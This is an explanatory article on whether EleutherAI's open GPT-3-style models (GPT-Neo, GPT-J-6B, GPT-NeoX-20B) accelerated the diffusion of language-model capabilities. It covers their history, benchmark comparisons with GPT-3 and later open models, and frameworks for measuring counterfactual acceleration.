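# Whether EleutherAI's open GPT-3 replications accelerated capability diffusion

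## GPT-3 and EleutherAI's open models

EleutherAI is a research group that began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model, in a paper that May and kept it on its own servers. Between March 2021 and February 2022, EleutherAI published GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were similar in design to GPT-3 but much smaller, and let anyone download them. Despite their size, they became an early test case in the debate over whether open publication spreads powerful AI sooner than it otherwise would.

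### Models, weights and access

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. Researchers call a model that works this way autoregressive.

The program performs a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters. They start out more or less random. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After a few hundred billion tokens, the parameters encode a good deal about grammar, facts and style.

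The weights are the values of the parameters at the end of training, stored in a file. The download page for EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter model, *gpt-j-6b*, lists a weight file of about 24 gigabytes, or four bytes per parameter. The main expense in making such a file is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that training takes, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Anyone who downloads the file gets the trained model without having to repeat that computation.

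Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, inspect the numbers it computes at each step, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. They can also give copies to other people, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. With API access, the customer sends text to the model and gets text back, but the model stays on its owner's servers. The owner can charge for each request, turn customers away, and change or withdraw the model at any time. Some owners also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, but the fine-tuned model stays on the owner's servers too.

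Using the released models required suitable hardware as well as the weights. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) recommended running the model, the largest of the three releases, on two high-end gaming graphics cards or a single workstation card, and warned that fine-tuning needed significantly more. The recommended hardware was within reach of a university group or a determined hobbyist, but the model was well beyond an ordinary laptop.

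### GPT-3 and its restricted access

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented it. A non-sparse model is roughly one that uses all its parameters on every token. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. The training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a write-up of a discussion among researchers. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture, apart from a change to how the model relates tokens to one another, and scaled up the model, the data and the length of training.

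GPT-3 could do more without fine-tuning than earlier, smaller models. Until then, a researcher who wanted a language model to translate or answer quiz questions would usually collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task and fine-tune the model on them. With GPT-3, the user could put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For example, a prompt might contain an instruction to translate English into French, a few English words with their French equivalents, and one more English word. GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning when the prompt included several examples, typically 10 to 100, and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction.

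GPT-2 had shown the beginnings of this ability but fell far short of fine-tuned models. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% with examples in the prompt, against 60.5% for the strongest fine-tuned model in the comparison that also answered from memory. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and write short news articles that human judges had trouble telling from real ones. Brown and colleagues also reported that it did poorly on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

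"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported results for eight models that OpenAI had trained, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. This was arguably the paper's most useful result for other developers, since it suggested that a known design would keep improving if somebody paid to train a bigger version.

The paper also described a fair amount of the method. Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) for all eight models, along with the proportions of web text, books and Wikipedia in the training data. OpenAI did not release the data or the weights, although it had open-sourced GPT-3's predecessors, as the technology news site VentureBeat pointed out in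 early 2021.

Outsiders instead got an API, which OpenAI (2020) announced on 11 June as a "text in, text out" service. It was in private beta, so people had to apply for access. Before releasing an application to the public, developers had to pass a review of how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI reserved the right to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and disinformation campaigns posing as grassroots opinion. Academics could apply through a separate programme, which began with very few researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants.

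OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the models through an API instead of open-sourcing them. The revenue would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have made much use of the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of an API, whereas it could not control an open release if harmful applications turned up later. The third reason matters most for what follows because it amounts to a claim that publishing weights, unlike selling access, is irreversible.

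In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while API customers kept their access (OpenAI, 2020). By then, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for API access.

### How EleutherAI began

Co-founder Connor Leahy told VentureBeat that the idea of replicating GPT-3 started as "something of a joke". Leahy suggested on a machine-learning server on the chat platform Discord that someone should replicate the model, and another member replied that they should do it in earnest. Leahy had previously tried to reproduce GPT-2 and still had free use of Google's custom AI chips, called TPUs, through a Google programme for researchers. In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own Discord server, which they first called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI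 (2021) recalled that the founders "didn't actually expect to get very far", but that it was the height of a pandemic and they had little else to do.

Anyone could join EleutherAI, which had no formal membership. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, few of them from academic machine learning. They wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 that the public could use and examine. The group remained a volunteer effort throughout the three releases and became a non-profit research institute only in early 2023, according to EleutherAI.

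EleutherAI aimed to train a model as large as GPT-3. According to VentureBeat, the team calculated that this would take at least two years, even with its generous allowance of TPUs. Around the start of 2021, CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered its GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI developers train their models. Without payment on either side, EleutherAI would train a GPT-3-scale model, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, publish the weights and thank CoreWeave prominently. CoreWeave would get an open model that its customers could use. Stella Biderman, another leading member, told others on the server that CoreWeave was also keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

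In early 2021 EleutherAI hoped to deliver the large model as soon as August, but it never did. A global GPU shortage delayed the hardware, and the biggest model EleutherAI eventually trained on CoreWeave's machines had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

### The three releases

| Release | Weights public | Parameters | Licence | Training hardware | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
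| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | MIT | Google TPUs | Sid Black, Leo Gao, Phil Wang, Connor Leahy, Stella Biderman |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Apache 2.0 | Google TPU v3-256, about five weeks | Ben Wang, Aran Komatsuzaki |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 12 servers | Sid Black, Stella Biderman, Eric Hallahan |

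EleutherAI trained all of these models on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text that its members assembled from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, books and web pages. Google's research programme donated the TPUs, and CoreWeave donated the GPUs. Both licences are permissive and let anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including commercially, while requiring little more than that they keep the licence notice.

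EleutherAI regarded the two GPT-Neo models as proofs of concept for something far larger, and left them in storage for several months before publishing them. The larger model had about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3. Even so, the group had OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in mind. EleutherAI's release note labels the download folders GPT3_XL and GPT3_2-7B, matching the names that Brown and colleagues had given their own models of those sizes. By EleutherAI's account, the members "really didn't think people would care that much", and the press coverage surprised them.

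EleutherAI produced GPT-J-6B while it was waiting for CoreWeave's hardware and had TPUs to spare. Two people did most of the work. In the release post, Komatsuzaki claimed credit for the proposal and overall plan, credited Ben Wang with writing the code and running the experiments, and thanked EleutherAI for "general assistance". Komatsuzaki added that the project had taken far fewer working hours than other large models, thanks to better software for Google's TPUs. GPT-J-6B performed about as well as the similarly sized 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, not the full model.

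Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, also wrote the widely read newsletter *Import AI*. In issue 253, published on 14 June 2021, he found it "quite mysterious" that Google supplied computing for replications of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it, and asked whether the company actually wanted such models to proliferate (Clark, 2021). He credited EleutherAI with at least publishing its reasoning, but said he might disagree with parts of it.

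GPT-NeoX-20B followed after what EleutherAI (2022) called "a year-long odyssey" of shipping delays and technical trouble. The group announced the model on 2 February 2022 but withheld the weights for seven days as a courtesy to the donors of its computing power. Black and colleagues lacked the resources to search for good training settings at this scale, so they used the GPT-3 values published by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI as a guide, choosing a learning rate between those listed for 13 and 175 billion parameters. They also published the training code and partly trained copies of the model saved every thousand steps.

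Phang and colleagues state that each of EleutherAI's three models was the largest publicly available English model of its type when it was released. They leave out Megatron, an 11-billion-parameter model that was public earlier but performed worse than much smaller models.

Critics argue that the releases gave many more people access to GPT-3-like capabilities sooner than they would otherwise have had it, and shortened the lead of companies that kept their weights private. Defenders reply that OpenAI's own paper had already shown others what to build, and that the open weights mainly gave safety researchers a model they could study.

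## What accelerating diffusion would mean

Critics who say that EleutherAI accelerated the spread of AI capabilities may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- Claim A, access: more people held a given capability sooner.
- Claim B, catching up: other developers matched the leading ones sooner.
- Claim C, frontier progress: the most capable models in existence, released or not, arrived sooner.

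Claim A can be true while B and C are false. If ten thousand people download an open model in the week it comes out, all of them can do something new on their own computers. But the download is little help to a company that wants to train a model of GPT-3's size, because the company still needs many processors and engineers who can make them work together. It also doesn't help a laboratory that already has a better model.

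One of these claims can be true while another is false in other ways too. A laboratory might read a competitor's paper, train a stronger model and keep it private, which would advance the frontier but give the public nothing. Or a company might spend a year rebuilding a rival's old model while the rival develops newer ones. The company would match the rival's earlier work, but the best models would come no sooner.

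### Measuring acceleration

All three claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let T(c, g) be the date on which a group of actors g first has a capability c. The counterfactual acceleration that a release causes is then:

T(c, g without the release) − T(c, g with the release)

If hobbyists could first run a model of a certain quality at home in June, and would have had to wait until December without the release, the acceleration is six months. If they would have had an equivalent model in June anyway, the acceleration is zero. It can also be negative. For example, a company might drop its plan to publish a better model because a free one already meets most of the demand.

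The three claims put different things into the formula.

| Claim | Capability c | Group g | What the date T marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Access | One that already exists | Users outside the leading developers | When a given number of them can use it |
| B. Catching up | One that a leading developer already has | Other developers | When one of them can build it |
| C. Frontier progress | One that nobody has yet | All developers | When the first of them builds it |

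Critics often state claim B in terms of the lead, the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and another developer matching it. Followers shorten the lead only if they speed up more than the leader does. If a release brings a follower's next model forward by five months and the leader's by two, the lead shrinks by three months. If it brings both forward by five months, the lead stays the same, although frontier progress has sped up.

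The answer also depends on whether "the release" means one group's release or several groups' releases taken together. If three groups are about to publish similar models within a month of one another, the first to publish brings access forward by a few weeks at most. But if all three held back, the public might wait another year.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, faced this problem when they asked whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication, by working it out alone, learning it from other attackers or reading somebody else's paper. They advise researchers deciding whether to publish to ignore the chance that somebody else soon will, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field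 to make. That may be good advice, but it concerns whether to publish, which the formula does not address. A finding that EleutherAI brought access forward by only a few weeks would not show that it was right to publish.

### The next comparable model as an upper bound

The release date is known, but when people would have gained the capability without the release is a guess. The simplest way to narrow that guess is to look for the next comparable model. Suppose one group publishes a model in June and another publishes an equally good one the following March. Without the June model, people would have had the capability by March at the latest, so the June release brought access forward by at most nine months. The true figure might be lower, since someone else might have published a comparable model before March if the June model had not already met the need.

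Nine months is an upper bound only if the March model would still have come out in March without the June release. Its developers may have used the June group's code or dataset, or found a sponsor because the June model was in the news. Without that release, they might have finished in September, or never have started. If they would have finished in September, the June release brought access forward by fifteen months.

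A more careful version skips any later model influenced by the first and uses the next one developed independently. This is hard in practice because a model can be partly independent, and developers may never publish their reasons for starting a project.

The later model also has to be comparable for the group in question. If its developer gives the weights only to approved researchers, or if it is too big for home hardware, its release sets no upper limit on how long hobbyists would have waited.

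### Cottier's terms and case studies

Ben Cottier traced how models like GPT-3 spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies written for that research organisation in 2022. Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring some artefact of AI research, which can be a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. The study covers four ways in which this happens:

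- Open publication: the developers make the artefact public, or allow someone else to.
- Replication: somebody trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one, and its scores on the same tests differ by no more than 2%.
- Incremental research: somebody makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two actors arrive at the same idea or result independently.

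By these definitions, EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed, then used open publication to spread the smaller models it had trained. GPT-NeoX-20B falls a little short of what Cottier calls a GPT-3-like model, which is a non-sparse model that predicts text and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

EleutherAI could still have helped other developers match GPT-3. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way partial releases by several actors add up. Datasets, smaller models, software tools and published methods together make a closed model easier to reproduce, even if its owner never releases it. EleutherAI released all of these. It also benefited from other people's releases. For example, Black and colleagues took training settings from OpenAI's paper.

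In a cascade, it is hard to say how much any one release contributed. A free dataset may spare a developer three months of collecting text, but the model is finished sooner only if the project would otherwise have waited for that text. If the developer spends those months waiting for processors anyway, the dataset saves work but not time. This is plausible because Cottier found that access to compute was probably the main obstacle to developing GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise.

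Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B. The project took about 500 hours, and most of the research took place between April and August 2022. It drew on public sources and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Cottier was fairly confident in the descriptions of what had happened, but warned that many numerical estimates spanned a factor of ten and that many of the main conclusions rested on argument and intuition. The study left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered so far. It ended about six months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, too early to cover much of what people later built with it.

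One of its findings bears on the difference between claims B and C. Cottier concluded that open artefacts such as training code mostly helped developers who were behind the leaders, such as Meta's AI researchers and EleutherAI itself. Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the processors, data and engineers they needed, but in Cottier's view they had not realised before GPT-3 how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale.

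### Artefacts and the knowledge that something is possible

An insight of that kind can spread without anyone sharing weights. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, compares how OpenAI handled GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones while it watched for misuse. Other researchers published their own copies within four to seven months. GPT-3 still had no open equivalent in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it.

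Shevlane attributes the difference to scale. GPT-2 generally fitted on a single GPU, but GPT-3 presented what he calls a "compute moat", because developers had to split it across many machines, which took money and engineering skill.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information, which its holders can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use remotely through an API. The barriers to copying GPT-3 protected it as information. Publishing only part of that information is a poor way to control how people use the tool. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that makes it produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but anyone determined enough could find substitute code online.

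Shevlane concluded that OpenAI closely controlled how its customers used GPT-3 but had no control over what other developers learned from the paper. Some OpenAI staff worried about this, and Shevlane heard that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper and its work on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more compute, data and parameters. Several Chinese groups later built models like GPT-3.

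EleutherAI's Connor Leahy told Shevlane that the only secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible, and that the same was true of GPT-3. He estimated that 99.9% of the damage came when OpenAI published the paper. That number is rhetorical, and he was defending his own project. His argument still weakens claim C somewhat, since a leading laboratory that had read the paper in 2020 probably had little to learn from a much smaller copy in 2021. It does not weaken claim A, because knowing that GPT-3 is possible does not let anyone run it.

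This argument is only partly convincing against claim B. OpenAI's paper showed that a rich company could build GPT-3, but not whether a small group could build something similar. Leahy told Shevlane that the engineering had proved manageable for "five to 10 good engineers", with the help of code that Microsoft had released for training a model across many GPUs. EleutherAI's success was evidence that a small group could do it, and other small groups could learn this without downloading anything.

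### Three invented cases

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use what is published but could not have worked it out themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what developers publish. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Code mostly helps less capable developers, since the best ones can reconstruct it from the paper. A strong scientific insight helps capable developers who had not quite reached it.

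Even when a release only widens access, the size of the acceleration depends on how one defines the capability. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a six-billion-parameter model and uses it at home to write stories. If the capability is writing stories with a model at least that good, by any means, and the hobbyist could already use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, the acceleration is zero. If the capability is writing them privately, on a home computer and without anyone's content rules, the acceleration is the time the hobbyist would otherwise have waited for another open model small enough to run there.

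A start-up fine-tunes the same model on legal contracts and sells a tool that summarises them. Its customers may get such a tool sooner, which supports claim A. But the start-up might have managed with an older open model or, from December 2021, by fine-tuning GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so the release may have saved it only a few weeks. Whether it has caught up with OpenAI depends partly on the definition, since its tool might match GPT-3 at summarising contracts while the company remains unable to train the underlying model. Any effect on the frontier would be indirect. Cottier notes that using a model can bring in profits and investment, which a company can then spend on development. For claim C to hold, that spending would have to make the world's best model arrive sooner, which seems unlikely for a business that summarises contracts.

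Suppose a large laboratory ignores the weights but reads the paper published with them, and copies a way of arranging the model's calculations that cuts training time by a tenth. Nobody outside the laboratory gains access to anything. A laboratory that is behind catches up slightly sooner, and one training the world's best model finishes it slightly sooner. On a 100-day training run the saving is ten days, or nothing if the laboratory's own researchers would have found the same technique in time. The saving would be the same if the model's developers had published the paper without the weights.

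## How the models compared with GPT-3 and with other open models

EleutherAI could make a capability available sooner only if its models had that capability and nobody else was about to publish a model that did. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B performed about as well as OpenAI's mid-sized versions of GPT-3, or somewhat better, but clearly worse than the full version. Other developers published comparable open models three to nine months after each release. On one reading of the test scores, Meta had published a model as good as GPT-NeoX-20B two months before GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

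### Training compute

Researchers usually estimate the arithmetic in a training run like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations.

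Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens. They used more text than OpenAI, but the model had only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's, so training took about 5.7 × 10²² operations, or 18% of GPT-3's total.

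EleutherAI reports that GPT-J-6B was trained on 402 billion tokens, which Komatsuzaki's release post rounds to 400 billion. That implies about 1.5 × 10²² training operations, or 5% of GPT-3's total.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of GPT-3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (larger model) | 2.7 billion | about 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| GPT-J-6B | 6.05 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5% |
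| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |

The hardware records provide a second estimate of the computation used to train the largest model. Black and colleagues ran 96 GPUs for 1,830 hours and measured about 117 trillion operations per second on each. That gives a total of 7.4 × 10²² operations, or 23% of GPT-3's total. The difference between the two estimates probably comes from interruptions and from calculations that the GPUs repeated to save memory. By either estimate, the model falls short of Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model.

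### GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B against GPT-3

A large difference in scale can produce only a small difference in benchmark scores. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 72.5% and the full model scored 76.2%, although the full model took about 13 times as much compute to train. A model that scores a few points below GPT-3 on a test like this can therefore still be much weaker.

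GPT-Neo was weak even for its size. In a comparison that EleutherAI published alongside GPT-J-6B, the larger GPT-Neo model scored 62.2% on LAMBADA and 55.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size had scored 67.1% and 62.8%. GPT-Neo's results were closer to those of the GPT-3 model half its size, which scored 63.6% and 54.7%. GPT-Neo was a modest improvement on GPT-2, which anyone could already download. It scored higher than GPT-2 on both tests but was worse at working out what a pronoun refers to.

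GPT-J-6B nearly matched the GPT-3 model of similar size. It scored 69.7% on LAMBADA, against 70.3% for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, and 66.1% on HellaSwag, against 67.4%. It was slightly better at working out what pronouns refer to and slightly worse at physical common sense. EleutherAI used about a quarter more compute than OpenAI used for that model, so the close match is not surprising. The full GPT-3 was well ahead of both, scoring 78.9% on HellaSwag.

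OpenAI's scores in this comparison come from its own paper, and EleutherAI warned that the two groups' scores might not be quite comparable because of small differences in how each ran the tests.

### GPT-NeoX-20B's results

Black and colleagues avoided part of this problem for GPT-NeoX-20B by running the tests themselves. They put the same questions to their own model and to four models that OpenAI sold through its API as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Da Vinci. They also tested open models from Meta with up to 13 billion parameters, known as FairSeq after the company's software library.

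OpenAI had not disclosed how large its four API models were. Leo Gao of EleutherAI inferred their sizes by running them on four tests and looking for the closest match among the scores in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Curie, for example, scored 68.5% on both LAMBADA and HellaSwag, close to the 70.3% and 67.4% that OpenAI had reported for its 6.7-billion-parameter model. He put Ada at about 350 million parameters, Babbage at 1.3 billion and Da Vinci at 175 billion. Gao noted that this "isn't ironclad evidence" and that OpenAI was probably still fine-tuning the models. Da Vinci's scores closely match those of the 175-billion-parameter model on every test, so it is reasonable to treat it as the full GPT-3.

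The scores below are percentages of correct answers with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | FairSeq 13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Curie | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.2 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
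| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.0 | 57.0 | 2.5 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 1.5 | 68.0 | 7.6 | 58.0 |

GPT-J-6B's HellaSwag score is 14 points lower here than in EleutherAI's earlier comparison, presumably because the two comparisons used different ways of counting correct answers. The scores are only useful for comparing models within the same table.

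On the first six tests, GPT-NeoX-20B scored between a quarter and half of the way from Curie to Da Vinci. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that the model came close to OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model. That is fair for LAMBADA, where the two were three points apart, but wrong for general knowledge, where Da Vinci answered 41% of the questions correctly and GPT-NeoX-20B answered 26%.

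Arithmetic was the exception. GPT-NeoX-20B beat Da Vinci at two-digit subtraction, and both it and GPT-J-6B were far better at two-digit sums than Curie or FairSeq 13B. Black and colleagues attributed this to the many equations in the Pile, but cautioned against concluding that training on the Pile makes a model better at unfamiliar sums. Other researchers had found that GPT-J-6B did best on the calculations that appeared most often in its training data. GPT-NeoX-20B scored only 10% on three-digit addition, against 34% for Da Vinci.

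All the models did badly on a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to chemistry. In its release announcement, EleutherAI (2022) gave averages of 29.0% for GPT-NeoX-20B, 27.2% for Curie and 33.4% for Da Vinci. Each question had four options, so random guessing would average 25%.

### GPT-NeoX-20B against FairSeq 13B

FairSeq 13B matters more than Da Vinci for the question of access, since anyone could already download it when GPT-NeoX-20B came out. Across 32 tests, Black and colleagues found GPT-NeoX-20B better than FairSeq 13B on 22, worse on four and within the margin of error on six, but many of the differences were only a point or two when the prompt contained no examples. In EleutherAI's announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B, FairSeq 13B had a slightly higher average over seven language tests, at 50.4% to 49.3%.

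GPT-NeoX-20B's worst result was on HellaSwag, where it scored four standard deviations below FairSeq 13B. GPT-J-6B also trailed the FairSeq model of its size on that test. Black and colleagues first suspected that the large amount of code and technical text in the Pile was the cause. But both EleutherAI models beat their FairSeq counterparts on LAMBADA, a rather similar test, by about as much as they lost on HellaSwag. The researchers called the poor HellaSwag performance "largely inexplicable".

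GPT-NeoX-20B compares better with the FairSeq models when the prompt contains examples. With five examples, its average score rose by 6.0 percentage points and GPT-J-6B's by 5.3, while FairSeq 13B's rose by 1.8 and the 6.7-billion-parameter FairSeq model's by 0.5. GPT-NeoX-20B improved from 57% to 99% on two-digit addition and from 26% to 35% on TriviaQA. A user who included examples in prompts, as people did with GPT-3, would probably have noticed the difference between GPT-NeoX-20B and FairSeq 13B.

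Black and colleagues also describe these gains as much larger than those of similarly sized GPT-3 models, but this claim is harder to assess. They could not afford to run OpenAI's models with five examples across the tests, and they took GPT-3's scores on the multiple-choice exams from another paper. On those exams, they found that GPT-NeoX-20B improved substantially with five examples and did better than GPT-3. However, the model's download page now also lists a public leaderboard score of 25.0% on the same exams with five examples, which is no better than guessing.

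### Other open models

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Black and colleagues knew of only five families of freely available models that were of the same general type as GPT-2 but larger. Two were EleutherAI's. The others were PanGu-α, FairSeq and Megatron-11B, whose published code did not work. Much larger models followed within six months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Largest size anyone could download | Access |
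|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Chinese team led by Huawei | April 2021 | 13 billion | Free download |
| FairSeq | Meta | December 2021 | 13 billion | Free download |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 30 billion | Free download; 175-billion-parameter version for approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 176 billion | Free download under a licence with use restrictions |
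| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | Public weights |

PanGu-α was more than twice the size of GPT-J-6B and appeared two months before it, but its developers trained it on Chinese. It was therefore no substitute for GPT-J-6B for English-speaking users, though EleutherAI's models added little to what it already offered Chinese speakers.

Google had also published large models that work differently from GPT-3. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey of open models, lists mT5, a multilingual model with up to 13 billion parameters. Google released it in 2020, before any of EleutherAI's models. One part of mT5 reads the input and another writes the output, and Google trained it to fill in missing stretches of text. Researchers normally fine-tuned such models for each task. Before GPT-Neo, then, people had a large open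 model they could fine-tune, but not one they could prompt with instructions and examples as they could GPT-3.

For English models that people could use in that way, these are the gaps between each EleutherAI release and the next comparable model from someone else:

| EleutherAI release | Next comparable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters (March 2021) | FairSeq, 2.7 billion (December 2021) | about nine months |
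| GPT-J-6B (June 2021) | FairSeq, 6.7 billion (December 2021) | about six months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) | OPT, 30 billion (May 2022) | just under three months |

In Black and colleagues' tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter FairSeq model and GPT-J-6B scored within about a point of each other on most language tasks, but FairSeq was five points ahead on TriviaQA and GPT-J-6B was far ahead on arithmetic.

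Whether GPT-NeoX-20B gave the public a comparable model sooner depends on what counts as comparable. If FairSeq 13B was good enough, the public already had one two months earlier. If GPT-NeoX-20B's better arithmetic and larger gains from examples count, the public would have had to wait at least until OPT without it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, reported that their models' average scores without examples followed the same trend with size as GPT-3's, so the 30-billion-parameter version was probably at least as good as GPT-NeoX-20B on general language tasks.

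The 30-billion-parameter OPT model was harder to run than GPT-NeoX-20B, though. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-NeoX-20B takes up about 41 gigabytes and fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards, while the OPT model takes up 60 gigabytes and is too large for them. A hobbyist with only two such cards would have had to compress it or use a smaller OPT model, and for that person the gap may have been longer than three months.

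### Whether the later developers were responding to EleutherAI

These gaps are upper limits on the acceleration only if the later models would have come out on the same dates without EleutherAI. That assumption is fairly safe for the FairSeq models. Meta's paper on them was about a design that uses only some of a model's parameters on each token, and the ordinary models served as comparisons. The research question was Meta's own, and EleutherAI's releases did little to answer it. PanGu-α's paper appeared a month after GPT-Neo, too soon for GPT-Neo to have prompted it.

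The papers on the three larger models all mention EleutherAI's work, but none gives it as a reason for the project. Zhang and colleagues complained that only a few well-resourced laboratories had full access to large models, which made the models hard to study. They named EleutherAI as an exception in a footnote. They said they aimed to match GPT-3's sizes and performance and let more researchers examine the result.

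Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, described EleutherAI as the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began, to show how far companies dominated the field. BigScience grew out of work by the company Hugging Face and French language researchers, and started after a French public body awarded it time on a supercomputer. The project aimed to include the many researchers whom the cost of training had shut out, and to cover languages other than English.

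In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to publish a model at least as good as GPT-3, along with the details of how to train it, because neither GPT-3 nor the details of how to train a model like it were public.

A paper's introduction is weak evidence about motives, since developers rarely write that they were keeping up with a group of volunteers. Meta and Tsinghua also both trained partly on EleutherAI's Pile, and BLOOM's long list of contributors includes Stella Biderman, Leo Gao and Jason Phang of EleutherAI. Without the group, any of the three models might have come out somewhat later or in a different form. OPT's May 2022 date is therefore a less secure upper limit than FairSeq's December 2021 date.

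### The first open models at GPT-3's scale

EleutherAI never reached the level of the full GPT-3, so it had no lead there. OPT's largest version roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of Meta's zero-shot tests and did worse on three, but only approved researchers could get its weights. BLOOM, released about two years after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download.

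BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3 but scored lower. Zeng and colleagues reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by 5.0 percentage points on LAMBADA and BLOOM by 13.0, which puts BLOOM eight points behind GPT-3. On the multiple-choice exams, GLM-130B was 0.9 points ahead of GPT-3 and 12.7 ahead of BLOOM. These are the developers' results for their own model, whose training included some instruction-following exercises that may have raised its scores.

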